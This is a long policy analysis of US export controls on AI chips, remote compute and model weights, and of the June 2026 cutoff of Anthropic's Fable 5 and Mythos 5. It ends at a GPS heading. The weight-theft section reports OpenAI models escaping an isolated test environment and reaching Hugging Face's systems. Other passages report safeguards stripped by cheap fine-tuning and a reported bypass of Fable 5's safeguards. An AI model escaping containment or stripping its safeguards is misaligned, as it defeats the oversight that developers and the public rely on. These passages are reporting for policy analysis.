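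The new license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is aimed at smuggling, so it applies regardless of who the data center's customers are. The exemption for companies with US headquarters depends on monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Konstantin Pilz, who founded the Center for Technology and Statecraft, told Rogelberg that smugglers would probably have to shift to Japan, Taiwan and Europe. BIS has reserved the right to add countries and has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in US export rules.

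### What fits under 12 million TPP

The threshold equals the TPP of about 758 H100s or H200s. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, these chips would need about ten and a half years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Buying newer chips hardly changes this, because each has a higher TPP, so fewer fit under the limit (about 333 for Nvidia's B200).

The table compares training runs of different sizes on a group of chips exactly at the threshold.

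| Training run | Operations | Time at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Jais (2023) | 3 × 10^22 | 28 hours |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 3.8 × 10^24 | 5 months |
| K2-V2 (2025) | 5 × 10^24 | 6 months |
| Most Claude models of 2026, at most | 10^26 | 10.6 years |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026), estimated | 9.4 × 10^26 | 99 years |

So the threshold is far too low to allow training a frontier model from scratch. A developer could still train a model like the leading open model of 2023, or improve someone else's open-weight model.

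The rule is much better at limiting who develops frontier models than at limiting who uses capable ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that its changes would prevent the use of computing power on a scale that allows "training or running of advanced SI models". But about 20 H200s can hold the weights of Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, so 758 have room for 37 copies. A Chinese company could stay below the threshold and still rent enough chips to run a strong model for espionage or weapons research, two of the dangers BIS cites, though not enough to serve millions of customers.

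### What a data center can know about its customers

The license requirement depends on what the exporter or operator knows. Under the EAR, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, so a company cannot avoid the requirement by choosing not to check. BIS expects data centers to investigate their customers, including whether companies or people in the restricted countries own any part of them, directly or indirectly.

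A data center operator can usually find out where a customer is headquartered. Identifying the customer's ultimate parent can be harder if the ownership runs through several countries, and the operator knows least about its customers' own customers. A cloud company in Singapore may rent a thousand chips in Malaysia and resell time on them to dozens of firms. The rule covers such indirect access, but the operator has to rely largely on what the reseller tells it.

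The exemption for recommender systems makes this harder, because the operator has to know what a customer is using the chips for as well as who the customer is. The same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day. If the operator rents out whole machines, its usage data may reveal a very large training run but not clearly identify smaller ones. ByteDance both recommends videos and develops AI models, so its statements about which chips do which job will matter a great deal.

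The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspicious customers to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Voluntary reporting would help with operators that already want to comply, but it would do little about those that profit from not asking about their customers.

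BIS would then need staff to follow up. Under the November rule, its licensing officers have to review applications from five more countries and from data centers anywhere in the world, on top of the conditions they already check in China and the Gulf. Inspections take even more effort. US agents needed help from Singapore's police to examine one company, Megaspeed. By threatening to penalize governments that tolerate evasion, Washington is in effect trying to get host states to do some of this work.

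### Checking where a chip is

A location check could replace some inspections. The most reliable kind uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key that only it holds. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so:

maximum distance in kilometers = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

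If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 5 milliseconds of sending a query, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away and cannot be in China. A slower reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because network congestion also causes delay. The method requires servers near the places where chips are supposed to be, and chips that protect their keys well enough to prevent other machines from replying in their place.

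Location checks would help against smuggling but not against renting chips remotely. A chip in Malaysia would pass every check even while a Beijing company used it over a network.

The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in May 2025, would require some form of verification. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism on every covered chip that a company exports, reexports or transfers abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, but only "to the maximum extent practicable". The department would choose among methods that include signals from the chip, site inspections and written statements from the company.

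Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, which gives a dishonest operator time to prepare, and considers a year too long given the speed of AI development. Under the March wording, the requirement would not cover chips already abroad unless someone moved or transferred them again. The bill's effect depends heavily on which mechanism the department picks, because a company's written statement would add little to what BIS gets today.

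The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, opposed the bill in March as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, has since disputed that it is infeasible. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports on his interview with MIT Technology Review, in which he recalled Nvidia's representatives responding, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. G42's offer to build location checks into its own data centers lends Foster some support, but a system run by one willing customer is easier to build than one that must withstand an operator trying to defeat it.

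Opponents also fear that the requirement would reduce American companies' sales. Three security companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, answered in a letter to congressional leaders that better verification would speed up export approvals and open new markets. Sputnik notes that all three develop location technology and would profit from the bill. Their argument is still plausible for countries like Malaysia, where most buyers must now apply for a license.

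### Objections to the rule and two bills in Congress

Data center operators have until January 19, 2027 to comment on the November rule, which BIS issued without consulting the public first. Morrison Foerster names the 12 million TPP threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites as key issues for industry comment. A company with data centers in several countries may have to separate the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest, which would leave some chips idle when demand shifts.

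The law firm also calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements "contestable". Operators who signed contracts with Chinese customers could rely on two BIS opinions that renting was outside the rules. BIS argues in the rule that the new control is "a logical extension of existing controls", because Chinese companies already needed a license to receive the same chips anywhere in the world. That is a good reason to control rentals from now on, but it does little to show that past rentals were violations.

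The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would give BIS firmer legal authority by extending export controls to remote access. The House has passed it, but the Senate has not. The Chip Security Act is closer to becoming law. It is one of three chip bills in the House's annual defense bill, and Congress is on track to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report of December 8. The Remote Access Security Act is not among the three.

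| | Chip Security Act | Remote Access Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Route it addresses | Smuggling | Renting |
| Main change | Commerce must require a way to verify whether someone has diverted a chip | Export controls would cover use of chips over a network |
| Status on December 9, 2026 | In the House defense bill; not yet law | Passed by the House; not yet law |

The November rule applies when chips leave the United States, or when they are transferred or put to a different use abroad, so it does not cover ByteDance's rentals from US cloud companies in data centers on American soil. After the rule took effect, SemiAnalysis still expected Chinese cloud companies to double their leased overseas data center capacity between 2026 and 2029.

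Letting Chinese companies use computing power in the United States has one advantage for Washington. If companies that lose access in Malaysia move their work to Virginia, US courts can order the data center operator to produce its records, and the government can cut off the customer without asking another country. The Chinese companies would still get the computing power until then, and would keep any weights they had already trained.

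## What is given up when model weights leave the United States

A customer that loses access to rented chips keeps any weights it has already downloaded, and no later decision in Washington affects that copy. Unlike chips, weights don't wear out or need spare parts, and they can be used in many places at once. Copying Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes takes about six hours over a one-gigabit office connection and less than four minutes over a 100-gigabit line between data centers. The copy works like the original, and the developer may never learn that it exists.

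Weights are useless without chips, so exporting both gives a buyer much more independence than exporting either alone. The 35,000 GB300s that G42 may buy have enough memory for about 3,400 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. If an American developer also gave G42 the weights of such a model, G42 could run it for years without help from the developer or Nvidia, and would depend on them only for newer models and chips.

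### Four degrees of release

A developer can let foreigners use a model in four ways, and these leave the developer with very different powers. In the table, "safeguards" are the training and filters that make a model refuse to do things such as help build a weapon.

| Release | Who can monitor use | Who can remove safeguards or retrain the model | Who can cut off use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access over a network from US servers | The developer | The developer; customers only through a training service it offers | The developer, at once |
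| Weights on a US-run server abroad | The developer or its American cloud partner | The developer or its partner, unless someone seizes or hacks the server | The developer or its partner, which can also erase the weights; the host state can cut the power |
| Weights at a foreign customer's site | The customer; the developer only if the system reports back | The customer, if it gets past the technical protections | The customer; the developer only through protections such as a key that expires |
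| Open publication | Each user, on its own machines | Anyone with enough chips | Nobody |

Network access keeps the most control in American hands, but it does not make safeguards secure. Many developers sell fine-tuning, which is brief extra training that adapts a model to a customer's needs. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20. A company that runs the fine-tuning can still inspect the examples, test the altered model and withdraw it, but it can do none of this once the customer has the weights. Gomes therefore goes too far in concluding that restricting the distribution of weights leaves the more basic weakness untouched.

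Developers already keep closed weights on servers abroad. Microsoft, for example, has served OpenAI's models from its data centers in Sweden and Japan. Customers there can send requests and pay for fine-tuning, but they do not receive the weights. If OpenAI uses Stargate UAE to train or serve its models, the weights will be in Abu Dhabi too.

An American operator that expects a host state to seize its data center can erase the model weights within minutes, but it would have to leave the chips behind. If it acts too late and the state extracts the weights, that is a greater loss than the chips, because the state can copy the weights to any number of sites, while the chips give it the computing power of only one.

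With Google Distributed Cloud, Google puts its hardware and software in the customer's own building. Since August 2025 it has offered its Gemini models on a version that needs no connection to Google or the internet. This suits governments that do not want a foreign company to see their data, but Google cannot monitor requests or switch off the model remotely. It has to rely on its contract and on technical protections, such as encrypting the weights so that they are readable only inside a sealed area of the chip. A customer that defeats those protections has permanent access to the model.

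Publishing the weights removes even those obstacles. The UK's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that a few dozen training examples could strip a model's safeguards in minutes, according to Gomes. The developer can take down its own download page but cannot delete other people's copies. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help at that stage, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious chokepoint for the largest models, since it takes about 20 H200s to hold Kimi K3, but a poor one for small models, which run on a laptop.

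### The control on weights that BIS never enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 treated these four kinds of release differently. It created a new export control code, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified such a strict control on the grounds that a terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights even once could have the model's full abilities permanently.

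The rule put no new limits on network access. Companies from the United States and the 18 favored allies could store controlled weights in most of the world without a license if they met security conditions. Any other company needed a license, which BIS would deny by default. Microsoft could therefore have put controlled weights on its own servers in the UAE, but G42 would have been very unlikely to get a license for its own copy.

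The rule made an exception for published weights, even though publication is the one release that nobody can undo. A developer could therefore publish a model that it could not have sold to G42. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that open models were weaker than the best closed ones, that none was known to have used more than 10^26 operations in training, and that researchers and small companies benefited from them. It said that this judgment held "for now".

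AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulatory text, lists the security conditions for storing weights abroad. Companies had to keep the weights on dedicated machines that held no other organization's data, and limit how fast data could leave through each connection. Any connection fast enough to leak all the weights within six months could offer only a narrow function, such as answering requests. For 2.8 terabytes of weights, that speed is about 178 kilobytes a second. A popular chatbot sends out more text than that, so security would have depended on the connection's design as well as its speed.

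The rule would also have applied US export law to the weights of closed models above the threshold that companies abroad trained on controlled American chips. G42's 35,000 GB300s could complete such a training run in 33 days. Under the rule, G42 would have needed a license to send the finished model to a partner in Egypt. BIS would have struggled to detect a secret transfer, but it could have punished one by withholding chips.

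In 2026, the control would not have covered many of the year's strongest models, because most of Anthropic's frontier models used no more than 10^26 operations. GPT-6 Astra, at an estimated 9.4 × 10^26, was well above the threshold.

The threshold would also have risen as open models improved, because BIS did not want to control closed models that were weaker than the best published one. Sebastian Raschka estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. If the number of training operations corresponded closely to a model's ability, a typical leading model would no longer have been controlled about three months after its release.

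None of this took practical effect. Until BIS deleted the code for weights in November 2026, companies had to decide for themselves, based on the risk, whether to comply with a rule that nobody enforced, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The United States still claims jurisdiction over a GB300 chip in Abu Dhabi but no longer has a general claim over the model that the chip helps to train.

### What legal control remains

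Woodward and Rogoyski point out that dropping the rule did not change the underlying law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 still lets BIS require a license by writing to a company directly, as it did in June 2026. Closed weights also remain subject to the EAR's general restrictions on embargoed countries, blacklisted companies and uses such as weapons programs. Some chip licenses also restrict weights, including those for H200 sales to Chinese cloud providers.

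US export rules no longer include a standing license requirement for model weights themselves. An American developer could probably sell QAI a copy of its best model without permission, unless BIS sent the developer a letter requiring a license or one of the general restrictions applied. QAI still needs US authorization for the chips to run the model on. The government therefore has firmer routine control over the hardware than over the weights, since it can block later chip shipments but cannot recall a file.

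Developers have their own reasons to keep weights secret, since the weights are their most valuable product and a customer with a copy no longer has to pay for each request. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite reports that leading developers have accepted government approval of who may use their most advanced systems. But the two consider these companies commercially fragile, because their borrowing and investment far exceed their earnings. A developer in financial trouble might accept an offer for its weights that it would otherwise refuse.

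### Protecting weights from theft

Weights held at a foreign site can be stolen even if the customer and the host state behave well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND, describes 38 ways to steal a model and defines five levels of security by the attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal groups and company insiders, and level 4 most ordinary operations by leading state hackers. Level 5 should hold even when the most capable states make the theft a top priority. RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would take years and help from national security agencies.

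Attackers have since gained better tools. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that over 18 months the best public models went from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. Each attempt cost about £65, and no model finished the attack. In July, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies published results from a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. The strongest closed models, running without their usual safeguards, succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts.

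These tests used weakly defended networks, not the secure systems where developers keep weights, so they do not show that AI can defeat a level 4 site. The real AI-run campaigns that Woodward and Rogoyski describe also exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software. Good basic security still helps, but many more people can now search for the one mistake an attacker needs to get in.

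A model may itself put its weights at risk. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment that the company believed was isolated. They found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame OpenAI's containment rather than any intention on the models' part. An operator abroad has to guard the weights against programs running inside its data center as well as intruders from outside. The CSIS visitors therefore had good reason to doubt that commercial security would suffice at G42's data center.

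Each additional site also raises the chance that a thief succeeds somewhere:

chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose that thieves have a 2 percent chance each year of stealing a model's weights from any given site, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that the sites' risks are independent. The chance of losing the weights within a year is then 2 percent with one site, 18 percent with ten, and 64 percent with fifty. A theft of weights from any one site ends the developer's exclusive control everywhere, whereas a theft of chips removes them only from that site.

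### What a three-month lead is worth

If anyone can download a model three months behind the frontier, a stolen or exported copy of a closed model gives its holder a head start of about three months, much less than "permanent access" suggests. The three-month gap is an average over many tasks, however, and it is wider in some of the most dangerous ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

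The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarize, shows what the gap meant in practice:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws in a browser component for which the model achieved the most severe attack, running its own code (of 41) | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in a simulated corporate network (of 32) | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
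| Full completions of that network attack (of 10 attempts) | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest models |

Woodward and Rogoyski add that the testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have had access to the same abilities. Withholding the weights keeps those safeguards in place. The fairest comparison for an export decision is therefore between Kimi K3 and a closed model whose new owner has removed its safeguards, which is close to what the testers measured.

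A lead of a few months can matter a great deal if defenders use it. Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. While only selected institutions have such a model, software companies can repair the flaws before a freely available one finds them. The Bureau of Industry and Security similarly argued in 2025 that a staged release would give time to understand each generation's risks and prepare for them. But Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organizations can fix them, in which case a lead of three or even seven months would leave many systems exposed.

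Gomes objects that restrictions push users toward systems nobody monitors. Most countries lack the chips to train a leading model, so open weights are one of the few ways they can run AI on their own terms. If they cannot get such models from sources that accept oversight, they will look elsewhere. Gomes cites chip smuggling and a survey of companies whose employees used banned AI tools. Neither shows what a government does when an American developer refuses to hand over its weights, but the availability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, makes Gomes's prediction plausible. Raschka puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed frontier. A ministry that insists on holding the weights itself can get a stronger model from China than from the United States.

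Withholding American weights thus does little to stop a foreign government from running a capable model, but it preserves a short lead in the most sensitive abilities and keeps American companies in control of the strongest models. The value of that lead also depends on what the Chinese government decides. Woodward and Rogoyski note that China could restrict its companies' future releases, for instance after someone used a Chinese model against Chinese interests. The gap between open and closed models would then widen, and access to American weights would become much more valuable.

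### Training on American models' outputs

A rival can also learn from a closed model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial" scale, TNW reported. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

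Distillation replaces only part of a developer's work. MiniMax allegedly took 13 million exchanges from Claude. If each contained 2,000 tokens, an assumption for illustration, the total would be 26 billion tokens. The Emirati model K2-V2 was trained on 12 trillion, more than 450 times as many. A company still needs the chips to pretrain its own model before it can use another model's answers to train it to reason through problems or write better code.

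Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from using US models to train its own. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington considered this the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the United States is losing more of its lead through network access to its models than through weights leaving the country, and keeping the weights at home will not stop that loss.

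That is still no reason to hand over the weights. A developer that serves its model over a network can spot thousands of accounts asking similar questions and slow them down or close them. A customer with its own copy could generate as many answers as its chips allow without anyone outside knowing. A rival that learns mainly from American models' answers also has to wait for the next American model to copy its improvements, though a rival that has developed strong methods of its own may not need to.

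### The encryption controls of the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States tried to control the export of strong encryption software, which, like model weights, people can copy for free. It classified the software as a munition, arguing that adversaries would otherwise gain secure communications. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the policy failed as knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software and American companies pressed for change. The government had dismantled most of the restrictions by 2000. The controls were also hard to enforce. They did not cover books, so in 1995 MIT Press printed the source code of PGP, an encryption program, as a book. Volunteers abroad later scanned a printed edition of a newer version and rebuilt the program.

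The precedent applies well to published weights. Export officers cannot intercept a file that thousands of people have already downloaded, and a ban on American releases would not stop Moonshot from publishing its own weights.

The comparison with encryption fits closed weights much less well. A few good programmers anywhere could write strong encryption software from published mathematics. Reproducing a frontier model takes thousands of chips, months of training and methods that leading companies keep secret. The United States controls the export of most of those chips, but it had no similar control over the inputs to encryption software.

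Encryption software and model weights also differ in how they run and age. An encryption program worked on any personal computer and could stay secure for decades. Kimi K3 needs a small cluster, and newer models surpass a leading one within months. Delaying the spread of encryption by half a year would have achieved almost nothing, but a similar delay for weights can cover most of a model's time at the frontier. However, the United States has to protect each new generation of models anew.

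### Whether publishing weights is speech

The encryption controls also raised a First Amendment question that the courts never settled. First Amendment law is especially strict about "prior restraints", rules that make people get the government's permission before they publish. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, argued that the export license requirement was such a restraint. A panel of federal appeals judges agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export controls violated the amendment.

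Programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to each other, but nobody reads trillions of weights that way, so a court could treat the file as a machine part rather than as speech. But researchers do examine weights to learn how models work, and publishing them lets others check and build on a scientific result. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

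Whether a license requirement for exporting weights restricts speech matters most for open publication. A developer that wants to publish its weights would have a much stronger claim than one that sells a single secret copy to QAI, whose claim would be weak because the sale tells the public nothing. The Constitution may thus give the most protection to open publication, which is the hardest kind of release to reverse. The AI Diffusion Rule avoided this conflict by exempting publication.

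A future rule covering the publication of weights would need better procedures than export licensing now provides. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and submit to prompt review by a judge. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary rules for challenging an agency's decisions in court. Congress would probably have to add such safeguards before BIS could be reasonably confident that the rule would survive a court challenge.

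## What happened when Washington cut off foreign access to two models

Customers used Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by sending requests over a network, without ever receiving the weights, so Anthropic could stop answering at any time. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used this dependence to cut off foreigners' access to both models, and within hours nobody could use either one.

### Eighteen days in June

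Anthropic had released the two models on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found and reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

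*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, considered the flaw grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputed the flaw's seriousness, saying that weaker models already on the market could do the same things.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. It required the company to get a license before providing the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason. A "foreign person" includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered an engineer on a work visa at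 Anthropic's offices as well as a bank in Frankfurt.

Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms also lost access, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic rather than the platforms, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

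Two weeks later, Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos 5. His June 26 letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees. A French engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 at an approved American utility but not at a French one. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

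The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and a share of its computing power for testing. Foreign security partners still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic "coordinated" with the government about who should get it, so Washington kept a say over foreign access after the license requirement ended.

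Washington has no way to act this quickly against an exported cluster. But the shutdown also cut off Americans, who had good reason to complain. HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality. If the company can sort its customers that way, a second order could cut off only foreigners, and the government would face less pressure at home to end it.

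### The legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used this power before. The second, from the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

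Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. BIS has sent them fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. A rule about Chinese and Russian intelligence services is an odd basis for refusing service to a law office in Toronto, though Mayer Brown accepts that foreign military intelligence services might want a model that is good at hacking.

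It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. The EAR cover sending an item abroad. They also cover "releasing" technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, which counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the department might have been trying to control, each with a different case for calling it an export.

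| What is controlled | Fit with the export rules | Whom it would reach |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Clearest, since they are the technology itself | Anthropic's foreign staff who handle them, but not ordinary customers |
| Dangerous answers | Plausible, if an answer contains information needed to make or use a controlled item | Foreign users who obtain such answers |
| Any use of the model | Weakest, since BIS had long treated remote use of software as a service and not an export | Every foreign user |

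The June order took the third course. It applied even to a foreigner who asked Fable 5 for a recipe. BIS's opinions on rented computing weighed against this course, as did the House's January 2026 vote for the Remote Access Security Act, which would hardly be needed if BIS already had authority over remote use.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds two arguments against the department. First, BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to a technology. A Fable user never sees the weights. Second, under the EAR, giving object code (the form of a program that a computer runs) to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

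The department could justify restricting a laboratory that sends millions of questions, because customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, but that risk does not justify a ban on every foreigner. The November rule on rented chips did not settle whether using a model is an export.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada who used Fable 5, sued in Washington on June 23 to have the order cancelled. It argued that the department had exceeded its authority under the 2018 act. Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

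Anthropic chose to negotiate, so no judge has decided whether the order was lawful, and the department can send the same letter again. An 18-day cutoff is hard to challenge because it will probably end before a court rules, and a company with 90 minutes to comply will usually obey first. In a June 18 letter, members of the House warned the department that the order could set a precedent for other developers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

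### What allies said and what they changed

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Evian, France, three days after the order. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI takes centre stage at G7*, points out that the order also came just as the European Union was preparing to join Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on supply chains for chips and minerals. The order looked very much like the American "kill switch" that Europeans had talked about for years.

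The table separates what governments and companies said from what they did. It draws on Bertuzzi, Associated Press reports (Newsday, 2026; Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*), and Abdullahi (2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). The company statements come from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

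| Who | What they said in June | Change in spending or purchasing |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Prime Minister Mark Carney said it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" | None announced with the remarks |
| France | President Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist" | Promised more money for French AI, without a figure |
| European Commission | Trusted partners should not face discrimination | None tied to the order; its plans to boost European technology came out before it |
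| Austria | The EU should explore hosting Anthropic | None; a proposal |
| Siemens, Renault, Orange, ChapsVision | They mix American, Chinese and European models so as not to depend on one supplier | None tied to the order; they described what they already did |

The French promise is the only change in spending that followed the order, and it came without a budget. Bertuzzi reports that European governments also disagreed about how much they were willing to pay for independence. The think tank CEPA says European and Asian customers now look to "less erratic" sources, but the reactions in the table are mostly intentions rather than purchases. Governments and large companies take longer than 18 days to change suppliers, so June is too early to look for the effect.

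Some of the first reactions were attempts to get more American AI. Macron asked the United States not to keep its best models to itself and explored ways for allies to get them through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Austria wanted to bring Anthropic to Europe. That would not have helped much in June, because an American company has to obey such an order wherever its servers are, and sending the weights to Vienna would have needed a license.

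Observers also disagreed about what the order meant. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that it was "inaugurating an era" of using American AI as a weapon against allies. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, replied that the order may have been a sound or a clumsy response to a security problem, but that nobody should read it as a deliberate kill switch against Europe. The facts support Christakis on intent, since the order did not single out any ally and the shutdown also affected Americans. But a European buyer loses access either way, and may find a dispute between an American company and its own government no more comforting as the cause.

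### Weaponized interdependence

In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman published a theory that helps explain these reactions. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users gain most by joining where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Farrell and Newman call the use of these powers "weaponized interdependence."

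One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to frontier AI, where the hub is a handful of companies and the cloud services that deliver their models. The June order closed a chokepoint. Fable 5 could also allow the panopticon effect. Anthropic keeps its customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A foreign customer's requests therefore stay with an American company for a month, and US authorities can demand them by legal order.

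From this literature Woodward and Rogoyski take a prediction, that coercion leads others to leave the hub and that repeated coercion makes them leave faster. The reason is easy to see from a customer's side. A backup supplier is worth paying for when:

yearly chance of a cutoff × loss the backup would prevent > yearly cost of the backup

Suppose, for illustration, that a cutoff would cost a German manufacturer $20 million and that keeping a second model ready costs $400,000 a year. The backup is worth the money if the chance of a cutoff is above 2 percent a year. The manufacturer could reasonably have put that chance close to zero before June 2026, but not afterward. Once it has the backup, another cutoff would hurt it less, so the threat of one gives Washington less influence over it. If it moves all its work to the backup, the United States can also no longer see what it does.

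Governments face the same cost calculation on a larger scale. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could run open-weight or licensed models for its own ministries and critical services for between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That is far less than the cost of training a frontier model, so governments are likely to respond to a cutoff first by setting up this kind of backup.

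Much of that insurance also comes from the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects by the think tank CNAS, in which about 70 percent of projects involve a foreign partner and four-fifths of those partners are American. A ministry that moves from Claude to an open-weight model on Nvidia chips no longer has to fear an order like the one in June, but it now needs Washington's approval, or at least its tolerance, to get more chips.

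### GPS and Galileo

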